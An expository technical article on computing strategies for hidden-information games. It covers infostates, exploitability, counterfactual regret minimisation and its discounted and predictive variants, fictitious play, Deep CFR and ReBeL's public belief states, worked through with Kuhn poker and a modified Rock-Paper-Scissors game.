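# Depth-limited subgame solving and ReBeL: computing strategies for large games with hidden information

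## Games with hidden information and what it means to solve one

Depth-limited subgame solving is a way of computing strong play in games whose players hold private information. Poker is the standard example. These games soon grow too large for a computer to work through from beginning to end, so the program solves a small part of the game around the current position, estimates what lies beyond that part, and repeats this as play continues. In many systems a neural network supplies the estimates. The central example is ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning). In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) trained its network on games the program played against itself, and the resulting player beat a leading human professional at two-player poker.

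Solving a game with hidden information means finding a strategy with no weakness that an opponent could exploit. Defining this precisely starts with what each player knows.

### What the players know

The theory is strongest for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's winnings always equal the other's losses. Chess and two-player poker are both examples, but a chess player sees the whole position, while a poker player has to act without knowing the opponent's cards.

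An *infostate* is everything one player has seen and done so far. Situations that differ only in what is hidden from a player share an infostate, so the player must act the same way in all of them. A *public state* is the sequence of observations that all players share. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate both with dice. Two players each roll two dice, showing one and hiding the other. Suppose the first player has a hidden 3 and a visible 4, and the second has a hidden 5 and a visible 6. The second player's infostate allows six possibilities, one for each face of the first player's hidden die. The public state, which includes only the visible 4 and 6, allows thirty-six.

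Game theorists more often speak of an *information set*, the group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), which translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, notes that the two ideas coincide for players who forget nothing.

A *strategy* (called a *policy* in reinforcement learning) gives a probability for each available action at every infostate of a player. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty at each infostate, and a mixed strategy randomises. Players usually need to randomise in games with hidden information, because opponents could otherwise infer their cards from their bets.

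### Equilibrium and exploitability

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, introduced a game small enough to check by hand. It is Rock-Paper-Scissors, except that the winner takes 2 points from the loser instead of 1 if either player chooses Scissors. Player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret, so player 2 has a single infostate that covers all three possibilities. These are player 1's payoffs, and player 2 receives the negative of each.

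| Player 1 chooses | Player 2: Rock | Player 2: Paper | Player 2: Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Let player 1 choose Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Each column of the table then gives player 1's average result against one reply:

- Rock: 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0
- Paper: 0.4 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0
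- Scissors: 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0 = 0

Only the mixture (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) earns zero against every reply. To earn zero against Rock, a player must choose Paper twice as often as Scissors. To earn zero against Paper, the player must choose Rock twice as often as Scissors. Since the probabilities add up to 1, no other mixture meets both conditions.

The game is symmetric, so the same mixture also works for player 2. When both players use it, their strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

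Most strategies that a computer finds are only close to equilibrium, and *exploitability* measures how close. A *best response* is the strategy that wins the most against a fixed opponent. Exploitability is the amount a best response wins, averaged over the two seats:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{\pi_1'} v_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)+\max_{\pi_2'} v_2(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big]$$

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, v₁ and v₂ are their average winnings, and each maximum is over every strategy available to that player. Suppose both players of the modified game choose each action with probability 1/3, as they would in the ordinary version. An opponent who always chooses Rock loses 1 to Paper and wins 2 from Scissors, gaining 1/3 per game on average. No strategy does better, and the same is true for the other player, so the exploitability is 1/3. If only player 1 uses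 equal thirds while player 2 plays the equilibrium, the exploitability is (1/3 + 0)/2 = 1/6. If both play the equilibrium, it is zero.

Published numbers follow different conventions. Some papers, including *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026), subtract each player's current winnings from that player's maximum. This doesn't change the total in a zero-sum game, because the two subtracted amounts cancel. The widely used OpenSpiel software reports NashConv, the sum over both players, while *StratFormer* (2026) reports a per-player figure, which is half of NashConv.

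Equilibrium is a sensible target in two-player zero-sum games because a player who uses an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does and even if the opponent knows the full strategy. The players also don't need to coordinate, because, as Brown, Sandholm and Amos note, any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

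The guarantee protects a player from losing on average, but it does not maximize winnings against a weak opponent. Against somebody who always chooses Rock, the mixture (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) earns zero on average, while always choosing Paper would win a point every game. Equilibrium players do better in poker, because their opponents have many actions that lose money.

### Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice and Texas hold'em

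**Kuhn poker**, which Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, uses three cards: Jack, Queen and King. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. Player 1 either checks (bets nothing) or bets one chip. After a bet, player 2 either folds and gives up the pot, or calls by matching the bet. After a check, player 2 either checks too or bets one chip, and player 1 responds to a bet by folding or calling. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The game has twelve infostates, and in equilibrium player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

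Bluffing appears even here. After a check, player 2 in equilibrium always bets the King and bets the Jack one time in three. If player 1 holds the Queen and faces that bet, calling costs one chip and can win the three in the pot. The bet comes from a Jack one time in four, so on average calling gains 3 × 1/4 and loses 1 × 3/4, which makes it exactly as good as folding. Player 1 should always call with the Queen if player 2 bluffs more often than this, and always fold it if player 2 bluffs less often. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how often the player makes it, which causes much of the difficulty of these games.

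**Liar's Dice** starts with two players secretly rolling the same number of dice each. They then take turns bidding that at least a certain number of both players' dice show a certain face, for instance "four fives". Each bid must name more dice than the last one, or the same number with a higher face. Instead of bidding, a player can challenge the last bid. The bidder wins if the bid is true, and otherwise the challenger wins. In the version that Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues used, the highest face is wild and counts towards any bid.

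**Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em (HUNL)** is the two-player form of the most popular kind of poker. In the standard research version, each player starts every hand with $20,000. One player puts in a *small blind* of $50 and the other a *big blind* of $100, and each gets two private cards. There are four rounds of betting, called the preflop, flop, turn and river. Three shared cards are dealt face up before the second round and one more before each of the last two. A player may fold, call, or raise by any whole-dollar amount from a minimum up to everything they have left. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five shared cards wins the pot. *Limit* hold'em uses the same cards but fixes the size of each bet and caps the number of raises.

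Researchers state poker results in thousandths of a big blind (*mbb*) per hand. With a $100 big blind, 1 mbb is ten cents. A player who immediately folds every hand loses the big blind and the small blind in alternate hands, an average of 750 mbb per hand. A commonly quoted target for a professional playing a weaker opponent is to win 50 mbb per hand.

### How large the games are

In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) counted the infostates of several poker games exactly. He also calculated the memory that a standard implementation of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the usual algorithm for approaching equilibrium, would need to solve each one.

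| Game | Infostates | Memory for standard CFR |
|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em, two players | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 523 terabytes |
| HUNL, blinds $1 and $2, stacks of $400 | 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ yottabytes |
| HUNL, blinds $50 and $100, stacks of $20,000 | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ | 1.09 × 10¹³⁸ yottabytes |

A yottabyte is about a trillion terabytes. The memory figures already allow for merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits.

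In January 2015 the Computer Poker Research Group at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program that plays a nearly exact equilibrium of the entire game of limit hold'em. The group merged equivalent hands, which left 1.38 × 10¹³ infostates, and compressed the data to about 11 terabytes. It then ran a faster variant of CFR for 68.5 days on 200 machines, or about 900 core-years. The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand.

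The group chose its stopping point by imagining someone who plays a perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years. After about 61 million hands, luck would still blur the result too much to detect a weakness under 1 mbb per hand with 95% confidence, so the group calls the game "essentially solved". Cepheus also wins in practice. Of the website visitors who played at least 500 hands against it, even the strongest fifth lost 87 mbb per hand.

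Nothing similar is possible for HUNL. Its size seems to come largely from how finely players can divide their bets. The games in the last two rows of the table both give each player 200 big blinds and differ only in this respect, but the finer division adds more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Most of the extra infostates are near-duplicates, and Johanson doubted that a program gains much from distinguishing a $101 bet from a $99 bet when the stack is $20,000.

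### Abstraction, blueprints and their weak points

The traditional way to handle large games was *abstraction*, which means solving a smaller game that resembles the real one. *Action abstraction* keeps only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. *Information abstraction* sorts hands into buckets and uses the same strategy for every hand in a bucket. Before the flop, the 1,326 possible two-card hands can be grouped into 169 buckets with no loss of accuracy, because hands that differ only by a relabeling of suits are strategically identical. Grouping further means merging hands that differ slightly.

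Merging hands makes a strategy easier to exploit, and researchers can measure this effect on small pieces of the game. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, solved HUNL positions from the final betting round, where a player can hold 1,081 different hands. Grouping the hands by their chance of winning gave an exploitability of 0.53% of the pot with 20 buckets, 0.33% with 50 and 0.19% with 200.

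In their example of what such grouping misses, a player holds A♥ 2♠ on a board of 7♥ 9♥ Q♥ 3♦ K♣. The hand is weak, but the player knows that the opponent cannot hold the ace-high heart flush, the best possible flush, and so can bluff more freely. Equally weak hands without that ace should be played differently. More buckets usually help, but *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) cautions that a finer grouping can make the strategy more exploitable, which is called a *pathology*.

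The solution of the abstract game, or any other rough strategy for the whole game, is called a *blueprint*. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, warn that in heavily abstracted games a blueprint may be far from the true solution. The blueprints of poker programs from that period were very far from it. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, examined four HUNL programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-place programs from 2016. The top three programs that year finished within 24 mbb of one another.

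Lisý and Bowling gave a simple opponent full access to the strategies of four programs and let it choose its bets by looking one action ahead. It won more than 3,180 mbb per hand against each program, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. These figures are lower bounds on exploitability, since a true best response would win at least as much.

Most of the losses came from the card grouping. The simple opponent won between about 2,600 and 4,000 mbb even when it could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything, options that the programs' abstractions almost always included. Keeping every card distinct did not solve the problem, because memory then allows very few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling tested one such program, which used only those four actions, in a slightly smaller game. A perfect opponent limited to the same four would win 90 mbb from it, but their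 simple opponent won 2,403 mbb when it could choose from 56 bet sizes.

The program had no computed answer to the unfamiliar bets, so it had to treat each as the nearest one it had an answer for. Brown, Sandholm and Amos call such a bet an *off-tree action*. Learning methods that train on a fixed set of bet sizes have the same problem, according to *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026).

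ReBeL uses no card abstraction and computes a separate strategy for each infostate as play reaches it. It still limits bets to a short list of sizes, with at most eight or nine actions per decision. If an opponent makes a bet outside that list, ReBeL adds it to the game it is solving.

The program starts from a *public belief state*, which is the public state together with the probabilities of each player's possible infostates, and builds the part of the game within a limited number of moves. It runs CFR on that part, using a value network to score the positions at the depth limit on every iteration. CFR's values for the starting position become training examples for the network. The program then moves to one of the positions at the depth limit and repeats the process until the game ends. It does this over a great many games. Against a real opponent it runs the same search with the trained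 network, although it no longer knows the other side's strategy. Researchers then measure how exploitable the resulting play is, compare that with the amount of computing used, and adapt the procedure to games unlike poker.

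## Counterfactual regret minimisation, step by step

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) simulates two players playing the same game against each other many times. After each round, it calculates how much better each action at every infostate would have done than the strategy just used, and shifts the next strategy towards the better actions. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) and used it to solve simplified versions of limit hold'em a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle. Most strong poker programs since then, including ReBeL, use some form of CFR.

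### Values and regrets at one infostate

A *history* is one exact course of the game so far, hidden cards included, so an infostate I usually contains several histories. For a pair of strategies σ, let π₋ᵢ(h) be the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to history h, leaving out player i's own choices. Let π(h, z) be the probability that play continues from h to the final outcome z, and uᵢ(z) what player i wins there. The *counterfactual value* of the infostate is

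$$v^{\sigma}(I)=\sum_{h\in I}\sum_{z}u_i(z)\,\pi_{-i}(h)\,\pi(h,z)$$

Leaving out the player's own choices amounts to assuming that the player tried to reach I. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the practical reason for this is that the updates stay above zero even at infostates the player rarely visits. If the player's own probabilities counted, a line of play that the player had dropped would produce no further information, and CFR could never detect that it had become a good one.

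The value of an action, v(I, a), comes from the same sum, except that the player takes action a at I and follows σ afterwards. The *instantaneous regret* of an action on iteration t is the amount by which it beats the current strategy, and the *cumulative regret* adds these amounts up:

$$r^t(I,a)=v^{\sigma^t}(I,a)-v^{\sigma^t}(I),\qquad R^T(I,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r^t(I,a)$$

*Regret matching* turns the totals into the next strategy. It ignores actions with negative totals and chooses among the others in proportion to their regret:

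$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^T(I,a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R^T(I,a'),0)}$$

If no action has a positive total, all actions get equal probability. The first iteration therefore starts from uniform play.

CFR returns the average of all these strategies. The average gives each iteration a weight equal to πᵢ(I), the probability that the player's own choices on that iteration lead to I:

$$\bar\sigma^T(I,a)=\frac{\sum_{t}\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)\,\sigma^t(I,a)}{\sum_{t}\pi_i^{\sigma^t}(I)}$$

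Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker always checks the Queen on one iteration and always calls if player 2 then bets. On another iteration, player 1 checks the Queen one time in ten and always folds to a bet. A plain average of the two strategies would call half the time, but weighting each by its probability of checking the Queen gives a strategy that calls 1/1.1, or 91%, of the time. With these weights, playing the average is equivalent to drawing one iteration at random and following its strategy for the whole hand.

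### One update in Kuhn poker

Suppose player 2 holds the Queen and faces a bet, and both players are still using their uniform first strategies. Player 1 has either the Jack or the King. Each of these deals has probability 1/6, and player 1 bets half the time, so each history has a weight of 1/12.

Calling wins 2 chips from the Jack and loses 2 to the King, which gives 2/12 − 2/12 = 0. Folding loses the one-chip ante either way, which gives −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. The uniform strategy calls and folds equally often, so the infostate is worth −1/12. The regret for calling is 0 − (−1/12) = +1/12, and the regret for folding is −1/6 − (−1/12) = −1/12. Only calling has positive total regret, so player 2 always calls here on the next iteration.

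In equilibrium, player 2 calls here only one time in three, which makes player 1 indifferent about bluffing with the Jack. A bluff loses 2 chips to the King. Against the Queen it averages zero, because it loses 2 a third of the time and wins 1 otherwise. The overall average is −1, the same as checking and giving up. If player 2 always calls with the Queen, player 1 can easily exploit this by no longer bluffing and betting only the King.

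The next two iterations show how the mixture comes about. After the first update player 1 bets every card, so on iteration 2 player 2's Queen faces bets from the Jack and the King equally often. Calling is again worth 0 and folding −1/3. The total regrets are now +1/12 for calling and −5/12 for folding, so player 2 keeps calling. Player 1 now loses 2 chips on every bet with the Jack, and on iteration 3 regret matching cuts the Jack's betting rate from 1 to 3/8. The King's rate drops only to 3/4, so one bet in three now comes from the Jack. Calling is right as long as more than one bet in four is a bluff. Once bluffs become rarer than that, folding starts to gain regret, but player 2 only begins to fold when the total regret for folding is above zero again.

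So the strategies overshoot one way and then the other. Li and Huang (2026) note in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* that, in general, the latest strategies can keep cycling while their averages converge. This is why CFR stores the average and discards the rest.

### Why low regret gives a near-equilibrium

A player's regret for the whole game is the difference between what the best single strategy would have won, chosen in hindsight, and what the player actually won. Averaged over T iterations, player 1's regret is

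$$\frac{R_1^T}{T}=\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\bar\sigma_2)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}u_1(\sigma^t)$$

Player 2's average strategy can stand in for the whole sequence here, since facing the average is the same as facing a randomly drawn iteration. The formula for player 2 has the same form. In a zero-sum game the players' actual winnings are opposite, so they cancel when the two formulas are added:

$$\frac{R_1^T}{T}+\frac{R_2^T}{T}=\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\bar\sigma_2)+\max_{\sigma_2}u_2(\bar\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

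The right-hand side is twice the exploitability of the average strategies. If each player's average regret is at most ε, the exploitability is at most ε, and neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

CFR, however, controls regret at single infostates and never looks at the whole game at once. Zinkevich and colleagues closed this gap by proving that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at that player's infostates. Regret matching keeps each of those small. If Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoff, |Iᵢ| the number of the player's infostates and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them, then

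$$\frac{R_i^T}{T}\le\frac{\Delta\,|I_i|\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The error therefore shrinks as O(1/√T), so halving the error takes four times as many iterations. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, a 2026 restatement of the theory, gives the same rate when CFR uses any other efficient regret-minimising rule instead of regret matching.

The bound covers the worst case and is usually very loose. In Kuhn poker, each player has six infostates with two actions, and payoffs range from −2 to +2, so the bound is about 34/√T. Guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 chips would take 11.5 million iterations. According to Brown and colleagues, programs that play large poker games typically stop after 100 to 1,000 iterations. The bound is too loose to be useful at that point, so the choice between CFR variants rests mostly on measurements.

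### Faster variants

In the Kuhn example, folding built up a negative total of 5/12 in two iterations, and that total would have had to rise above zero before player 2 could fold again. *CFR+*, which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, resets every negative total to zero after each update, so a player can return to an action as soon as it becomes useful. It also gives later iterations more weight in the average and updates one player at a time.

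CFR+ is typically at least ten times faster than CFR, although its proven bound is worse by a factor of two. Cepheus, the program that essentially solved limit hold'em, used it. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, found that CFR+ performs relatively poorly in games where some mistakes lead to very large losses. Their example is a choice between payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000. Uniform play on the first iteration leaves the first two actions with regrets of 333,333 and 333,334, and each later iteration changes them by half a point or less, so CFR+ needs 471,407 iterations before it always chooses the best action.

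*Linear CFR* gives iteration t a weight of t in both the regrets and the average strategy, and it settles after 970 iterations. The two figures are consistent, since the weights 1 + 2 + … + 970 add up to about 471,000.

Brown and Sandholm then generalised the idea to *Discounted CFR*. On each iteration t, before adding the new regret, it multiplies positive regret totals by t^α/(t^α + 1), negative totals by t^β/(t^β + 1), and past contributions to the average strategy by (t/(t + 1))^γ. Other CFR variants correspond to particular values of α, β and γ. In the table, a value of ∞ for α or β leaves the corresponding totals unchanged, and −∞ resets them to zero.

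| Variant | α | β | γ | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | Baseline, and the simplest proofs |
| CFR+ | ∞ | −∞ | 1 or 2 | Games without very costly mistakes |
| Linear CFR | 1 | 1 | 1 | Sampling, neural networks |
| Discounted CFR | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | Poker |
| Discounted CFR for pruning | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Solvers that skip bad actions |
| Predictive CFR+ | ∞ | −∞ | 2 | Most games other than poker |

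With β = 0, the program halves every negative total on each iteration. This keeps the totals of bad actions from falling far below zero, which speeds up learning but interferes with *pruning*, or skipping actions whose totals are deeply negative. Pruning can cut computation and memory more than tenfold in some games, which is why there is a separate setting of β = 0.5. Combining Linear CFR's weights with the zero floor of CFR+ did worse than either method alone in the games Brown and Sandholm tried. Their Discounted CFR beat CFR+ in every game they tested.

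*Predictive CFR+* (2021) uses the latest instantaneous regret as a prediction of the next one. It counts that regret a second time when computing the next strategy, but leaves the extra amount out of the stored total. It does very well in many games, but Discounted CFR beats it on the final betting rounds of HUNL.

Alternating the players' updates matters as much as any of these settings. Proofs normally assume that both players update at the same time, but in practice player 1 updates first and player 2 responds to the new strategy. Li and Huang put the gain from alternating at one to two orders of magnitude and call it largely unexplained. They found that the popular explanation, that player 2 benefits from something like a perfect forecast of the opponent's next move, cannot account for the gain alone. They compared two versions on a family of two-by-two games. In one, player 2 added the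 information from player 1's update to the stored regrets, as alternation does. In the other, player 2 used that information to pick the next strategy and then discarded it. The second version ended between 5 and 154 times further from equilibrium.

Theorists have also tried to improve on the 1/√T rate. Other optimisation methods with a proven 1/T rate have existed since the early 2000s, but CFR variants usually beat them in practice. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) introduces a variant of regret matching whose total regret stays constant, which gives the 1/T rate. For sequential games, this result requires an equilibrium that uses every action with positive probability. Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, because folding the King is always a mistake.

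### Schedules that change the discount over time

Discounted CFR with γ = 2 forgets its early strategies only briefly. By iteration 19 the multiplier on past contributions has already reached 0.9, so crude early play leaves a lasting mark on the average. Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm, in *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*, a paper from 2026, start γ at 30 and lower it steadily to 25. In a run of 1,000 iterations the multiplier now takes 272 iterations to reach 0.9. The full schedule, for iteration t out of n, is

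$$\alpha=1+\tfrac{3t}{n},\qquad \beta=-1-\tfrac{2t}{n},\qquad \gamma=30-\tfrac{5t}{n}$$

Discounted CFR uses all three formulas, while Predictive CFR+ uses only the one for γ. The change takes fewer than 15 lines of code, but the user must fix the number of iterations in advance.

On ten benchmark games, after 1,000 iterations, the scheduled Predictive CFR+ had an exploitability 12.5 orders of magnitude lower on average than the best earlier variant. That average is a poor guide to large poker games because much of it comes from small games, such as a Battleship variant and Liar's Dice with one four-sided die, where exploitability kept falling exponentially until the run ended. The scheduled Discounted CFR was more than ten times better than the scheduled Predictive CFR+ in six-sided Liar's Dice and in two versions of Leduc poker, a small two-round game. On HUNL endgames, Zhang and colleagues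 compared only the Discounted variants, and the scheduled ones did well. They recommend scheduled Discounted CFR for large poker games and scheduled Predictive CFR+ elsewhere, but acknowledge that the advantage can shrink as games grow.

The schedules perform better than a fixed γ of 2 in the measurements, but their guarantee is weaker. Both error bounds shrink at the 1/√T rate and contain a factor of one plus the largest γ. This factor is 31 for the schedules and 3 for the fixed γ.

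Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, found a similar remedy by automated search. They gave the code of CFR+ to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The winning program had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 small games, in a comparison that included scheduled Predictive CFR+. Its most important rule leaves the first 500 of 1,000 iterations out of the average. Removing that rule raised exploitability about a hundredfold on games not used in the search. A version cut down to three rules was about six times worse on the four games that guided the search, but slightly better on the rest. Much of the original's complexity therefore only fitted those four games.

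### Fictitious play

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is another way besides CFR to reach equilibrium by repeated play. Each player computes a best response to the opponent's average strategy and adds it to their own average. In the modified Rock-Paper-Scissors game, where Scissors doubles the stakes, both players start from equal thirds. Their first five best responses are Rock, Paper, Paper, Scissors and Scissors, and the average of these is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Rock and Scissors are then equally good replies, and the average continues to circle the equilibrium of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in ever smaller loops.

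Fictitious play provably converges in two-player zero-sum games, but very slowly. Brown and colleagues sped it up with *Fictitious Linear Optimistic Play* (FLOP), which borrows the weights of Linear CFR. Each player responds to a mixture that gives the opponent's latest strategy extra weight:

$$\pi_i^t=\arg\max_{\pi_i}\,v_i\!\left(\pi_i,\;\tfrac{t}{t+2}\,\bar\pi_{-i}^{t-1}+\tfrac{2}{t+2}\,\pi_{-i}^{t-1}\right),\qquad \bar\pi_i^t=\tfrac{t-1}{t+1}\,\bar\pi_i^{t-1}+\tfrac{2}{t+1}\,\pi_i^t$$

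The extra weight shrinks as t grows, so the responses approach true best responses, which is enough for the convergence proof to still apply. In poker and Liar's Dice, the measured error fell at a rate of nearly 1/T in the long run.

After 1,024 iterations on a whole game of Liar's Dice with one six-sided die per player, Linear CFR still had a much lower exploitability than FLOP, 0.002 against 0.039. With two three-sided dice each, the exploitabilities were 0.002 and 0.057. ReBeL can use either algorithm inside its search. When it uses CFR on a game cut off at a fixed depth, it needs the form called CFR-D. CFR-D and the modification CFR-AVG keep the update rules described here and change only how the values at the cut are obtained.

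### What an iteration costs

CFR must store two numbers, the cumulative regret and the cumulative strategy, for every action at every infostate. Kuhn poker needs only 48 such numbers, but there are far too many to store for the full HUNL game.

The time for an iteration depends on the number of histories. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) divides each iteration into stages: passing the players' probabilities down the tree, valuing the final positions and those at the depth limit, carrying the values back up, and updating the regrets. Sorting the hands by strength lets the program value each showdown in a single pass instead of comparing every pair of hands, so the time grows with the number of hands rather than its square. On a desktop machine, a depth-limited HUNL tree with more than a billion histories took 47 to 54 milliseconds per iteration,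 which allows about a hundred iterations in five seconds. The choice of variant affects only the regret update, so a faster-converging variant adds almost no time per iteration.

*Monte Carlo CFR* makes each iteration faster by visiting only a random part of the game tree. *External sampling* tries every action of one player and samples a single action for the opponent and for chance. *Outcome sampling* follows one path from the deal to the end of the hand. Dividing each result by the probability of sampling it keeps the regrets correct on average but makes them noisy. This noise is a problem for CFR+ because it resets negative totals to zero, even when they come from unlucky samples, but keeps positive totals that come from lucky ones.

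Zinkevich and colleagues already sampled the cards in their original experiments. Their largest simplified poker game had 1.65 trillion histories, but each iteration visited only 18,496 of them. One processor core completed about 750 iterations a second, and two billion iterations took just under 14 days on four processors. The final strategy's exploitability within the simplified game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. After 200 million iterations, it was below 13 thousandths, even though each history had been visited fewer than 2.5 times on average.

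Sampling also scaled well. The largest game had about 255 times as many histories as the smallest but used only 20 times as many iterations, and its final exploitability was lower. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, variants of Monte Carlo CFR later computed the blueprints for Libratus, which beat top professionals at HUNL, and for Pluribus, which beat elite players at multiplayer poker.

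### Deep CFR: networks in place of tables

Sampling saves time, but the tables still need an entry for every infostate. *Deep CFR*, from 2019, replaces the tables with neural networks that can estimate regrets for infostates that were never sampled. On each iteration it samples parts of the game and stores the resulting regrets in a large buffer. It then trains a network from scratch to predict the cumulative regrets, and regret matching on the network's output gives the next strategy. Another network learns the average strategy from a second buffer. In play, the program runs this network once per decision and does no search.

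Later methods were mainly designed to reduce noise. DREAM learns the values of histories and subtracts them from its samples, which makes the results vary less without changing their average. ESCHER computes the regrets directly from learned values, so it depends on those values being accurate.

These methods still imitated plain or Linear CFR. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why the faster variants were hard to copy. Linear CFR's total regret is a weighted sum, so a program can rebuild it from a buffer of old samples. Variants that set negative totals to zero need the previous total on every iteration. The paper's program therefore trains each new network to match the old network's output, with the floor and discount applied, plus regrets from fresh samples. It also divides each regret by the opponent's probability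 of reaching the infostate, because those probabilities become tiny in long games and networks struggle to learn values that differ by many orders of magnitude.

Xu and colleagues tested two versions, one of which also predicts the next regrets. On most of eight small games, both converged faster than DREAM and than Deep CFR with outcome sampling. In flop hold'em, a larger poker game, the methods trained on 100 million sampled hands and then played 20,000 hands against five simple rule-based opponents. The new versions won 11.6 and 11.3 chips per hand on average, while DREAM lost 2.0 and Deep CFR lost 7.8. The researchers did not measure exploitability in this game, which would be a much stronger test than beating fixed rules, and none of the opponents used search.

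## Cutting the game at a fixed depth and valuing the positions at the cut

Even the fastest variant of CFR has to reach the end of the game to compute an action's value. Chess programs avoid this by searching a few moves ahead and giving each position where they stop a value, which estimates the result if both sides play their best from there. The modified Rock-Paper-Scissors game, in which Scissors doubles the stakes, is a small example of why this method fails when players have private information.

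### Why one value per position is not enough

Suppose a program plays as player 1 and looks one move ahead. The cut falls after player 1's secret choice and before player 2's reply, so the positions at the cut are Rock, Paper and Scissors. In equilibrium, player 2 replies with the mixture (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), against which each choice earns player 1 exactly zero. With all three positions valued at zero, always choosing Rock scores as well as the equilibrium mixture, and the program cannot recover (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) from those values.

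Brown, Sandholm and Amos trace the failure to the assumption that player 2's reply stays the same whatever player 1 does. If player 1 always chose Rock, player 2 would switch to Paper, and Rock would be worth −1. So the value of a move depends on how often the player makes it. Chess doesn't have this problem because the opponent sees the move and can reply to it alone.

DeepStack and ReBeL get around this by counting the probabilities of the hands each player might hold as part of the position. The poker programs Modicum and Pluribus instead leave the position as it is and let the opponent choose among several ways to continue from it.

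### Beliefs as part of the position

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues explain the public belief state with a thought experiment. Two players each get one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a changed version of the game, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, which makes 3 × 52 = 156 numbers. The referee looks at the player's real card, picks an action at random using the probabilities announced for that card, and carries it out.

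Everyone hears the announcement, so everyone can update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each card by the announced probability of the action with that card, then rescale the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker checks with every card, as one equilibrium strategy does. After the check, player 2 is equally likely to hold the Jack, Queen or King. Player 2 announces a bet with every King, one Jack in three and no Queens, and the referee bets. The products are 1/3 for the King, 1/9 for the Jack and 0 for the Queen. After rescaling, the King has probability 3/4 and the Jack 1/4.

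The referee's game has no hidden information. A position in it consists of the public observations and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. The game is strategically identical to the original as long as the players know each other's strategies. This condition holds automatically when a program plays against itself, but a human opponent does not announce a strategy, so playing against one raises a separate problem.

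The idea comes from research on teams whose members have different information. Garrido-Merchán credits a 2013 theorem by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, which uses a fictitious coordinator to turn the team's problem into one for a single decision-maker. He adds that a closely related conversion works only for someone who knows the rules well enough to keep the beliefs up to date.

With beliefs in the position, looking one move ahead works again. Let player 1 announce Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Player 1's value is then

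$$V_1(r,p,s)=\min\big(p-2s,\;\;2s-r,\;\;2r-2p\big)$$

The three terms are player 1's average results against Rock, Paper and Scissors, and player 2 picks the reply that gives player 1 the smallest result. Choosing each action with probability 1/3 is worth −1/3, always choosing Rock is worth −1, and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is worth 0, the maximum. A search over announcements would find the equilibrium.

A program can't try every announcement in a larger game, however, because each one consists of 156 or more continuous numbers. It needs a direction in which to change the current announcement.

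### Infostate values as slopes

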